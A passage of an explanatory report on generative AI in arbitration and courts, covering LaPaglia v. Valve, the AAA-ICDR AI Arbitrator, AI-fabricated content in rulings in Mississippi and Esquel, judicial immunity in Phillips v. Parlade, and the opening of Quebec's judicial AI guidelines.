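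LaPaglia had also claimed a refund for a defective game, testified about it, and been cross-examined by Valve. He said that Saydah's award did not address this claim at all, an omission that received less attention than the passage about Roblox. He attributed it to 23 customers' cases being heard together, which may be right. But leaving out a claim is better evidence of inattention to the file than writing clumsily about Roblox.

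Valve replied that the only supposed evidence of AI use was a clerk's question to ChatGPT about one paragraph, but LaPaglia's case also relied on the unsupported facts and Saydah's remarks. Valve's other points were stronger. An arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations. The petition also attributed to an 1853 Virginia case a quotation that the case does not contain, so LaPaglia's side had apparently not read the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a legal blog post, traced the words to an annotation in an old printed volume, which a legal AI company had reproduced on its website.

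### A dismissal over $75,000

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on any of this. The Federal Arbitration Act lists reasons for cancelling an award but does not give federal courts the power to hear every petition to cancel one. LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law in the petition itself or a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000.

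LaPaglia's competition claims arose under federal law, but the Supreme Court had held in 2022 that judges must look only at the petition to cancel the award, not at the original dispute. The petition concerned the arbitration agreement and the handling of evidence, which are not federal questions. On its face, Saydah's award was worth zero dollars. LaPaglia wanted to count the legal fees he could have recovered by winning a new arbitration, and said at least $65,200 would be reasonable. Adding that to the most he could have received in damages, $9,800.16 after tripling, gives $75,000.16. The judge held that he had given no basis for the fees and that she could not count them anyway.

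Valve had meanwhile asked a court in Washington State to confirm the award, and told the California court that it had done so on 30 June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes LaPaglia as the first person to ask a court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI's help has outsourced the role. The federal court did not answer that question. Most consumers have claims far below $75,000, so others who suspect that an arbitrator used AI will probably have to go to state courts, unless their petitions raise a federal question. They can't reargue the case before the arbitrator either. Adams and Reese's *AI in Arbitration* explains that, under several rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), an arbitrator may correct clerical mistakes after an award but may not reconsider the merits.

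### What counted as proof

The Quebec applicants had one kind of evidence that LaPaglia lacked: reference numbers. A judge can check whether a reference number leads to the cited case without relying on anyone's opinion about style. This evidence was also central to the award. LaPaglia had several suggestive facts, each with an innocent explanation. No court has weighed them, so the dismissal was not a ruling that they were insufficient.

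A court may decline to find that AI was used even when a ruling cites an invented case. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, discusses *FJL v TGO*, a South African appeal from July 2026 over which school two children should attend. The acting judge's judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a case that did not exist. Justice Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the fictitious case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers. The appeal did not depend on whether the acting judge had used AI, so Opperman could be more cautious than Sheehan.

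South African law also has an older test that does not depend on who wrote the award. In 1999, Milo wrote the first draft of an award as an arbitrator's assistant, and the losing side challenged it. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to such help. It said the test was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". That is hard to establish when an arbitrator has used AI, because there is usually little evidence besides the draft.

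Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without a sign as obvious as a hallucination. Gleiss Lutz also expects later cases to be less straightforward. A careful user can remove some of the signs that parties have relied on so far, or might try next, more easily than others.

| Possible sign | What it can show | Effect of careful use |
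|---|---|---|
| Authorities that do not exist | Nobody checked them | A database search removes it |
| Facts from outside the record | Someone went beyond the evidence | Comparing the draft with the file removes it |
| Clumsy or repetitive prose | Very little | Editing removes it |
| A long award soon after a long hearing | There was little time to think | Waiting a month removes it |
| An argument or claim that goes unanswered | The writer may not have known the case | Only someone who knows the file will notice |
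| Chat logs and time records | What the arbitrator asked, and when | They may remain, but parties can seldom get them |

In the oven dispute, the arbitrator might upload the file, ask for an award and receive one for €9,000. She then looks up each citation, corrects a date, deletes an unsupported sentence about port strikes and signs three weeks later. The bakery's lawyers would find no false citations like those in Jeanniot's footnotes. The award could be identical to one she wrote after studying the file for three weeks and deciding everything herself. The lawyers could not expose her with the kind of proof that succeeded in Quebec, though the same proof would expose an arbitrator who decided the case personally but checked the award badly.

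If she read the cases rather than just confirming that they existed, her checking gave her a chance to notice that the strike clause might require notice to arrive. But an assistant or another program could have confirmed the award's citations just as well.

The bakery's best clue would be an award that never mentions the mail-server log. Its lawyers could ask why, although a court that may not review the merits will probably treat the omission as a mistake about evidence. They would do better to raise the arbitrator's use of AI before the hearing. Under the AAA's guidance, arbitrators are to disclose their use of AI tools to the parties, and Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use them. If the bakery and the seller had agreed at the outset that the arbitrator would save her prompts and note her provisional view before asking for a draft, the bakery would at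 least have a dated document to request.

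## An AI system that drafts the award: the AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator

The parties in Quebec had to work out for themselves that their arbitrator had used AI. Since 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international arm, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), have offered a service in which both sides agree in advance to the use of AI. The AI Arbitrator analyses the case and drafts the award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The parties know that AI is involved, but it is less clear how much of the deciding the human does.

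### What the parties agree to

At launch, the service took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents, without hearing witnesses. By early December 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) also offered it for commercial cases, according to the product's web page, *AI Arbitrator*. The oven dispute would now qualify if the bakery's owner put her testimony in writing. The AAA also expects to expand the service to consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government.

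The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 awards, and Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the AAA's Svetlana Gitman describing it as "designed to replicate a human judgment". The journalist Lauren Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that it runs on OpenAI's models and refers to handbooks in which human arbitrators explain how they evaluate parts of a case. The system analyses only what the parties submit, according to *AI Arbitrator* (2026), an AAA post about its safeguards. That should make facts from outside the file, like the ones LaPaglia complained of, less likely to appear, although a model can still misdescribe a document in the file.

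The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set the terms. A claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it declines, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration if the contract has an AAA clause. By opting in, both sides consent "to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision in the case". The human arbitrator reviews that decision, revises it as needed, validates it and finalises it. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), in force at launch, did not include the words "revising as needed".

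The American Arbitration Association states on its product page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own" and that only the human decides. One can reconcile this with the rules, since a preliminary decision binds nobody. But the AAA has a reason to want both descriptions. It can rely on the parties' consent only if they accepted that the AI would decide something, and a complaint about delegation is easier to answer if the AI decided nothing.

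### From the first submission to the signature

The claimant files its arguments, evidence and any legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The AI summarises each party's filings, and that party confirms or corrects the summary. The AI then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the key issues, and both sides can comment on it.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party may object to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, and the wording of the rules suggests that the AAA will replace the arbitrator whenever a party does so.

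According to Feiner, the human arbitrator next reads the summaries and the parties' comments, then clicks through screens on which she confirms or edits each issue. The AI writes an analysis of each issue, to which she can add feedback, and uses both to draft an award with brief reasons. She may approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, as under other AAA rules, she can correct only clerical and arithmetical errors.

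The parties see the AI's summaries but never its analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the summary of the bakery's case leaves out the mail-server log, the bakery can correct it before the human arbitrator reads anything. The parties in *P v Q* and the Yukos case had no such chance to correct a helper's work. Suppose instead that the AI's analysis treats the seller's notice as effective when sent. The bakery could reply that the contract uses "send" in another clause and "give" in this one, but it doesn't know that this argument is needed.

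The parties don't see a draft in ordinary arbitration either, though that draft comes from the tribunal that heard the arguments or from its own assistant. Showing the parties a draft would invite the losing side to argue the case again. A modest remedy would be to show them the questions the AI identified as decisive under each issue, without its answers. The bakery would then learn that the meaning of "give" mattered and could address it.

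Bridget McCormack, who led the AAA when the service began, told Feiner that parties like the process because it makes them feel heard. A 2022 study that Feiner describes offers some support for this. People in the study thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but thought it fairer to speak before an AI judge than not to speak at all. Many overworked arbitrators never ask a party whether they have understood its case, so a process that does ask may be an improvement. Under *Morgan*, however, the person who decides must consider the evidence, and a human arbitrator may only skim the summary a party has approved, even if it is excellent.

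### Few cases and no rate of changes

The service had one case on its docket when McCormack gave the interview summarised on Decoder's February podcast page, *The surprising case for AI judges* (2026). Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not produced an award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA's product page gives no later count of cases or awards.

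The same page advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of 35–45%. These figures come from early testing. In October 2025, before anyone could file a case, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* already reported test results of 20–25% and "35% or greater". The AAA has also projected that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%, which is about twice the advertised 20–25%.

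The larger cut looks optimistic because the AI saves the human arbitrator's time, while the rules give most of the schedule to the parties. If both parties use all the time allowed, the response and the three rounds of submissions take 40 business days, and the human arbitrator has five more. That is 63 calendar days, not counting the feedback stage. A case could finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties filed early or the AAA started counting later.

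The AAA's public pages do not report how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft, which would be the most useful figure for judging the human's role. The AAA told Feiner that human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the AI as with each other. That comparison is hard to use without a number, and it leaves unclear whether arbitrators who disagree then change the award. Even a published rate would need interpretation, because a low rate could mean that the drafts were good or that arbitrators read them carelessly.

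### Guidance that forbids delegation

In 2024, the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) published voluntary guidelines on AI in arbitration. Under Guideline 6, arbitrators should not delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool, especially their decision-making. AI must not replace their independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. The guidelines do not require arbitrators to disclose every use of AI, but an arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must tell the parties first and, where practical, let them comment.

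The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline is more specific about which tasks should stay with the arbitrator. It warns against using AI for legal research, interpreting the facts or applying the law to them if this could influence a decision. It also encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using AI. The AAA's guidance, as summarised by Bloomberg Government, requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, verify AI output against trusted sources and disclose the tools they use.

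The AI Arbitrator does well on disclosure because both parties know about it before they file a submission. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The AI applies law to facts in its analysis of each issue, and that analysis is meant to influence the decision. Under the SVAMC's wording, compliance depends on whether the human arbitrator also does her own analysis, so that the AI's does not replace it. If she only reads the AI's analysis and finds nothing wrong with it, it is hard to say that she has analysed the case independently.

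Such guidance mostly has force only if the parties or an institution adopt it, but California's *SB 574*, which became law on 30 September 2026, prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of the decision-making process to a generative AI tool. The wording closely follows the SVAMC's, as does a rule on disclosing AI-generated information from outside the record. Like most California statutes enacted in 2026, the law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

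While the bill was pending, Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* predicted that cases arbitrated in California could not use the AAA's service, and the Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* said the law would make the service "virtually unusable" there. That is a natural reading of "any part", because an AI that makes a preliminary decision seems to be doing part of the deciding.

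The AAA could answer in two ways. It could argue that the human arbitrator delegates nothing, because the parties gave the AI its task before anyone appointed her. But that would defeat the law's purpose, since any institution could avoid the ban by writing the AI into its rules. The better answer relies on the bill's wording. An early version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed also made arbitrators responsible for the whole award even if they used AI "to assist with the decision-making process". Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s SB 574* describes a similar clause in the bill that later went to the Assembly. A legislature that wrote this must have thought that an arbitrator could use AI to help decide without delegating the decision. A court would then have to ask whether the AI assisted the human arbitrator or replaced her, which is close to the test in *P v Q*.

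Federal law may also limit the ban. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration. No one has settled whether a human decision-maker is one of those attributes, but if it is, a state law that protects it hardly interferes with arbitration.

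### How far consent goes

Sheehan began his reasoning in the Quebec case from the parties' expectation that the person they chose would decide. When parties use the AI Arbitrator, the software chooses the person for them, and they know that software will write the first decision. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. On that view, an informed business that wants a cheap, quick answer about an unpaid invoice should be able to get one. Its usual alternative may be to write off the debt, because a lawyer would cost more than the invoice.

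The parties' consent is a good answer to the objection that they did not get the person they were promised. But they consented to a procedure in which a human arbitrator reviews and validates the preliminary decision. If she signs the draft unread, they have not received that procedure. A losing party could then rely on the terms of its consent to argue that she exceeded her powers, one of the few grounds for challenging an award that the federal Act recognises.

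Schmitz doubts that an American court would enforce an award that no human had approved. The AAA's design formally avoids that problem because a human always signs the award. A court concerned with substance would have to examine what that person did before signing.

Consent also means less when a party can't freely refuse. Today each side opts in through the AAA's platform, and a respondent who prefers a human can refuse without penalty. Parties who are unsure can agree to a non-binding award. Parties would have less choice if the AAA extended the AI Arbitrator to consumer and employment cases. For example, a phone company could include the AI Arbitrator in terms that its customers accept without reading. Those customers would have formally consented, but they could have refused only by giving up the phone.

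Some limits apply whatever the parties want. In French domestic cases, Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the arbitrator to be a natural person, and a company named in the arbitration agreement may only organise the arbitration. A French court might find the requirement met because a human signs the AAA award. But the article concerns who carries out the arbitrator's mission, and a court could reason from the rule about companies that software that proposes who should win is doing more than organising the case, which means tasks like scheduling and passing on documents.

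Enforcement abroad raises a similar difficulty. A winner who wants to seize assets in another country usually relies on the New York Convention of 1958, which requires courts to enforce foreign awards unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies. If the loser complains that the procedure departed from the parties' agreement, the winner can reply strongly that the loser consented to the AAA's rules. But a court may also refuse an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, and the parties cannot waive that ground by contract. If a country requires human arbitrators at home, its courts might find that an award breaches public policy when a human only approved a machine's decision, or they might accept the human's signature as enough. Awards in small American construction disputes seldom need enforcing abroad, so the first test may well come from a commercial case.

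### Validating an analysis and adopting a draft

The American Arbitration Association's article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (12 June 2026) explains why human judgment remains essential. It argues that a good arbitrator considers the record, evaluates competing arguments, applies the law and explains the outcome. In this design, the AI produces a first version of each of these. The table compares the AI's share of the seven acts with the human arbitrator's.

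| Act | The AI | The human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the parties or reading the record | Summarises the submissions | Reads the summaries and comments; the rules do not expressly require more |
| Framing the issues | Lists them | Confirms or edits the list |
| Weighing evidence | Analyses it issue by issue | Can add feedback |
| Choosing the outcome | Proposes one in the draft | Approves or changes it |
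| Giving reasons | Writes them briefly | Can edit or rewrite them |
| Verifying the text | Supplies references to the record | Has to find and correct any mistakes |
| Taking responsibility | Nothing | Signs and issues the award |

She starts only the last of these herself. For most of the others, she responds to something the AI has already done, which puts her in a weaker position than an arbitrator who tells a secretary what to write. Her position is not obviously weaker than that of the co-arbitrators in *P v Q*, who also worked from someone else's draft. But they already had a preliminary view, and their draft came from a colleague with the same duty to decide.

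The AAA's sequence has one advantage over handing an arbitrator a finished award, because the arbitrator sees the list of issues before she sees an outcome. If the AI has overlooked whether the seller had to give notice, for example, she can add that issue, and the analysis will then cover it.

The disadvantage is that the arbitrator gets the AI's analysis before she has to give her own. The Hague court in the Yukos case could suppose that the decision came before the draft, but nobody can suppose that here, because the platform presents the AI's analysis first. She can open the submissions on the first day and make up her own mind, as a conscientious arbitrator would, but no screen that Feiner describes requires her to answer an issue before the AI does.

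She should at least be capable of it. The AAA draws its arbitrators from its own roster and trains them to review the AI's analyses, so the problem in *Sacheri* is unlikely to arise. Time is the greater worry. If she charged $400 an hour, the $2,500 fee would pay for little more than six hours, even if the AAA kept none of it. That may be enough for the oven dispute, which has one contract, a few emails and a server log, but it would not be enough for the hundreds of pages that Feiner mentions as the starting point of an ordinary case.

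The rules are weakest on how many of those pages she must read. They appoint her "to hear and decide the case" and require diligence, from which a court could infer a duty to read the submissions. But for her task at the end, they mention only reviewing the draft award. In an online discussion hosted by ACR-GNY, a New York association for dispute-resolution professionals, Lisa Renee Pomerantz thought the human would have to go through the documents to see whether the AI had interpreted them properly, and wondered how efficient the process would then be. Some of the promised saving seems to depend on the human reading less.

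So validating can amount to deciding, but only if the arbitrator knows the file well enough to reject the AI's analysis and is willing to do so. Adopting the AI's text is then little different from adopting a secretary's. The AAA could make that knowledge and willingness more likely with two changes. It could expressly require the arbitrator to read the parties' submissions, as Belgium's CEPANI does for tribunals that use secretaries. It could also have her type a provisional answer to each issue, a sentence or two long, before the AI's analysis appears. In the oven dispute, she might write that notice has to arrive and that she believes the owner. If she then signed an award for €9,000, she would have to explain to herself why she had changed her mind.

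Those answers would also be evidence. The platform presumably records what the arbitrator opened, what she edited and when, which is far more detail than the time sheets in *P v Q* gave. A losing party may never see these records. The AAA supplies copies only of case documents that it considers neither privileged nor confidential, and users of the service agree not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff as witnesses. If the bakery suspected that its arbitrator had approved every screen in ten minutes, the AAA could probably check this in its records, but its rules do not require it to confirm or disprove the suspicion.

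## Court rulings issued with unchecked AI text: Mississippi and Argentina

In mid-2025, two judges issued rulings containing AI-generated text they had not checked. In Mississippi, a federal judge's order cited evidence and a court decision that do not exist, and an appeals court eventually gave the lawsuit to a different judge. In Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge left a chatbot's reply in a criminal conviction. An appeal court annulled the conviction that October, but a higher court reversed the annulment five months later.

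### A restraining order with invented facts

Mississippi's House Bill 1193 restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025 to block it. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order to suspend the law until the court could hear both sides properly.

Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the order's errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two officials nobody had sued. It stated without evidence that three universities had cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. It attributed four phrases to the statute, including "critical race theory", that are not in it. It cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four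 people who do not appear in the record.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and on 23 July the court replaced the order. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the new version had the old date and no explanation. Wingate refused to put the original back on the public docket and called its errors "clerical". The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

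"Clerical" poorly describes these errors. To obtain a restraining order, the plaintiffs had to show imminent harm, and cancelled programmes at three universities would be evidence of it. A free-speech challenge also depends on what the law forbids, so the invented quotations affected the main legal question.

### The review that the draft skipped

In October 2025, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2025) asked Wingate what part AI had played. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and chat tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. His chambers had put this early draft on the docket by mistake, without that review. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human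 oversight". By "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to errors in the core legal reasoning.

This explains the first order but not the replacement, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. No such case exists, though the order attributed it to the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Either the replacement also skipped the review, or the review missed the false citation. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, according to Robinson, but Wingate did not mention it in his October letter. His chambers seem to have corrected the errors on the state's list without checking the rest of the order.

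Wingate also did not say whether he had read the first order before it was issued, though Arrington reports that he signed it. He could easily have missed an invented case, but he had a better chance of noticing that 11 of the listed plaintiffs were not parties to the case.

Wingate has since required a second clerk to independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff to print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is a good one because staff cannot print a case that does not exist, but it would have caught few of the errors in the July order. Most of the invented material there concerned the parties, the evidence and the statute, so the second clerk would have to find it.

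### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

On 18 August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi’s ban on diversity programs in public schools will remain blocked* reports that he considered the challenged parts of the law too vague and not neutral between viewpoints, and thought they would discourage people from speaking. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, had to review this injunction, not the July order.

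In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, decided on 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the proceedings had been "a botch job, to say the least" and that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The court imposed no sanction. It also did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, although it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the last paragraph, which contains the orders, so the panel was unanimous only about the remedy.

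Smith's opinion criticizes the fabrications that Robinson and Arrington describe, which were in the restraining order and its replacement. Smith also held that Wingate had misread real Supreme Court decisions, an error judges also make without AI. An appeal court can vacate an injunction for that error alone, whoever drafted it.

The fabrications do more to explain the change of judge. The Fifth Circuit calls its power to order such a change extraordinary and has two tests for using it. Broadly, they concern whether the judge could put earlier views aside and whether a reasonable observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. Smith found that the case met both.

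He then blurred the two complaints by writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. Wingate has admitted to AI use only in the July draft, which isn't evidence that software misread the precedents. The suggestion also isn't very charitable, because a judge who leaves the law to software has skipped part of the job, which is worse than trying to apply a precedent and misreading it.

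### A chatbot's reply in a robbery conviction

On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri sentenced a man in Esquel to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. Much of the evidence came from nearby security cameras. A police officer who had watched the footage said he recognised the man, and an expert compared the images with photographs of him, his clothes and his car.

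The defence tried to exclude both pieces of evidence. It had seen no formal records of how the police extracted the footage, and the date on the expert's report differed from the examination date the defence had been given. Richeri rejected these objections in part IV of his written judgment. A line in Spanish just above that part translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

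The judges who heard the defence's appeal found the line while considering the same objections. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), dated 15 October, they unanimously annulled the conviction, although neither side had complained about AI. They ordered a new trial before a different judge, who could not impose a longer sentence, and barred the prosecution from showing footage it had failed to play at the first trial. They also referred Richeri's conduct to the province's highest court, which supervises its judges.

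Each of the three gave separate reasons. Carina Estefanía thought the line and the text after it suggested that Richeri had probably delegated the decision, and that at the very least he had failed to supervise the tool, since he signed a judgment with its reply still in it. Martín Zacchino could not tell whether Richeri had used the chatbot to tidy his own text or had let it work out the legal answer. Hernán Dal Verme held that reasons of unknown origin are no better than bare assertion, which the province's procedural code does not accept as reasoning.

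Dal Verme also looked for reasons in the verdict that Richeri had announced orally at the end of the trial. He found only a remark that Richeri had considered the two objections and thought the evidence valid. That was too little to replace the written reasons, but it helps show who decided the case, because Richeri had committed himself to the conviction and to admitting the evidence before he issued the written judgment. The word "re-edited" also suggests that the chatbot was reworking an earlier text. Richeri may also have asked it for advice before the verdict, but there is much stronger evidence that he delegated his reasons than that he delegated the outcome.

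Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* (2026) compares Esquel with a 2024 case in Colombia, where a judge had openly included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in a ruling about an autistic child's therapy. Colombia's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand, and the timing of the judge's ChatGPT use helped him. The paper contrasts this timing criterion with the Esquel court's demand for a traceable record of the reasoning.

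The most damaging error, which Zacchino describes in a footnote, is the claim in part IV that the footage had been "presented and played" at the trial. The prosecution never played it. The leftover line shows that Richeri did not proofread the page, but the false claim suggests a worse failure, because he had presided over the trial and should have known what happened there.

### Why the conviction stands for now

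The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, cancelled both the annulment and the new trial. The court explained in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that a judgment may be annulled only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The court's own *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) require judges to review AI output and forbid them to delegate decisions to it, but a breach of those directives does not automatically invalidate a judgment.

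The court added that deliberation is secret and that a judge need not account for the materials he used. In its view, an appeal court should examine the reasons he gave, and if it cannot reconstruct how he wrote them, that does not prove that a machine replaced his judgment. The Dutch court in the Yukos case reasoned similarly about the tribunal's assistant.

This remedy suits the defendant's appeal better in one respect. He had asked for an acquittal or, failing that, a lighter sentence, but the first panel annulled the judgment over the use of a chatbot and never reached his arguments. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut sent the appeal to a new panel, which must answer those arguments. That panel can examine whether part IV justifies admitting the evidence, and whether it matters that nobody played the footage, without having to find out who wrote the text.

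The approach cannot detect a judge who delegates the whole decision and receives a flawless draft. The court insisted that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling, but it gave appeal courts almost no way to check this. Giammalva Bonfigli considers this the central problem. He accepts that judges sign clerks' drafts and sees no reason in principle why they could not adopt a machine's draft, as long as somebody can verify that the judge reviewed it critically.

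No ruling from the new panel has surfaced. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* records that the highest court opened an ethics investigation of Richeri. Giammalva Bonfigli notes that the March decision left the referral in place, but no outcome of the investigation has become public.

### Suing the judge

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal case in Nevada, a man sued a state judge for damages, alleging that she had left a ruling in his case entirely to AI. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, so that they can decide cases without fear of being sued. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human judgment was not a judicial act, and that delegating it entirely took the judge outside her jurisdiction.

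Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments, according to the August 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. To decide whether an act is judicial, a court asks whether judges normally perform that kind of act and whether the judge was acting in an official capacity. Issuing a decision in a pending case qualifies. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI, or whether the law would have allowed it.

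So immunity depends on the type of act, not on how well or how personally the judge performed it. If the oven dispute had gone to court and the judge had signed an AI draft awarding €9,000 without reading it, then on Navarro's reasoning the bakery could not have sued the judge for the missing €6,000. It could still have appealed and argued that the judge never considered the mail-server log. Its best argument on appeal might have been that the judge delegated everything. Immunity also does not protect a judge from professional discipline.

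### Text, outcome or decision-maker

The available remedies correct different things, and some leave the original problem in place.

| Remedy | Text | Outcome | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement order, Mississippi | Corrected in part | Law stayed blocked | Same judge |
| Vacated injunction and reassignment, Fifth Circuit | New judge starts afresh | State can enforce the law again for now | Different judge |
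| Annulment and new trial, Esquel (later cancelled) | New judgment | Open | Different judge |
| New appeal, Chubut | New panel reviews the reasons | Conviction stands unless the panel changes it | Trial judge keeps his role; new appeal panel |
| Discipline | No change | No change | Possible sanction |
| Damages | No change | No change | Immunity protects the judge |

Replacing the text is quick, and judges can do it themselves. It may be enough if the judge decided the case properly and the errors made no difference. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that on the day Wingate withdrew his order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained fake quotations and misstated how earlier cases had ended. But a judge who has already announced an outcome may look for new support for it instead of reconsidering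 it. When Wingate's chambers removed the false claim about three universities, the case for imminent harm became weaker, but the law stayed blocked.

If the judge never decided the case, a better text from the same chambers does not solve the problem, because someone still has to consider the evidence and reach a decision. That is the best argument for a new trial or a new judge. An appeal court rarely knows whether the judge failed to decide the case or decided it and issued a faulty text. The Esquel judges treated that uncertainty as a reason to annul, while Chubut's highest court required proof of harm. Requiring proof is easier to defend in a commercial dispute than in a criminal case, where the defendant faces prison and cannot see how the judge worked.

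Changing the outcome can also harm people who were not at fault. The plaintiffs in Mississippi did not write the July order and did not oppose its correction. Since the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the state has been able to enforce House Bill 1193 against them while a new judge takes over. They would probably have lost the injunction anyway, because the majority also found serious legal errors. But an appeal court that vacates an order only because of fabrications should consider protecting the parties in the meantime.

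Discipline makes the judge bear the consequences. In May 2026 Spain's judicial governing body opened proceedings against a judge who had uploaded a whole case file to ChatGPT to draft a judgment and forgotten to delete the questions, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). An investigator can ask a judge questions that a losing party cannot. But even if the judge were severely sanctioned, the parties still would not know from the sanction whether the judgment was right.

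### What signing should have caught

The judges should have caught most of these errors before signing, because a judge who signs a ruling is supposed to have read it. Reading the ruling once would have exposed the chatbot's line in Esquel. In Mississippi, comparing the ruling with the complaint would have exposed the false plaintiffs, and searching the statute would have shown that the four phrases were not in it. Discovering that the Fourth Circuit case was invented required a database search.

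The misread precedents are a different kind of error, because Wingate might have studied each one carefully and still reached an interpretation that the Fifth Circuit rejected. A judge's signature can't prevent sincere legal errors, which litigants can appeal.

The judge's signature failed as a safeguard for different reasons in the two courts. Wingate's chambers had several layers of review, so the clerk could treat Perplexity's text as provisional, and anyone who saw the order later could assume it had already been checked. Zacchino considered whether a subordinate might have drafted part IV of Richeri's judgment, but noted that Richeri had no subordinates. Richeri's own reading was therefore the only check before the judgment went out.

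Wingate's second clerk therefore addresses a weakness that Richeri did not have, and gives everyone else one more person to rely on. The printed cases are more useful because the judge can quickly see whether one is missing. Wingate's chambers could extend the rule to facts by attaching the statute, the list of parties and every declaration that an order cites. That would have exposed nearly all the fabrications in the July order. In Esquel, the equivalent check on the footage would have been the trial record, or just Richeri's memory of the trial.

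## Written limits for judges: the Quebec guidelines and European law

On 31 August 2026, four months after Justice Sheehan annulled Jeanniot's award, the chief justices of Quebec's four levels of court signed common guidelines on generative AI. They advise judges not to use it for legal reasoning or for drafting reasons. European law lets courts use AI for much of that work, but regulates the systems and specifies what the people overseeing them must be able to do. Both sets of rules apply while the judge is still working, whereas the appeal courts in Mississippi and Argentina dealt with AI text that a judge had already issued.

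### What Quebec's judges should not use AI for

Quebec's courts' *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* apply to judges from the municipal courts up to the province's Court of Appeal. They advise judges not to use generative AI for:

- substantive legal reasoning
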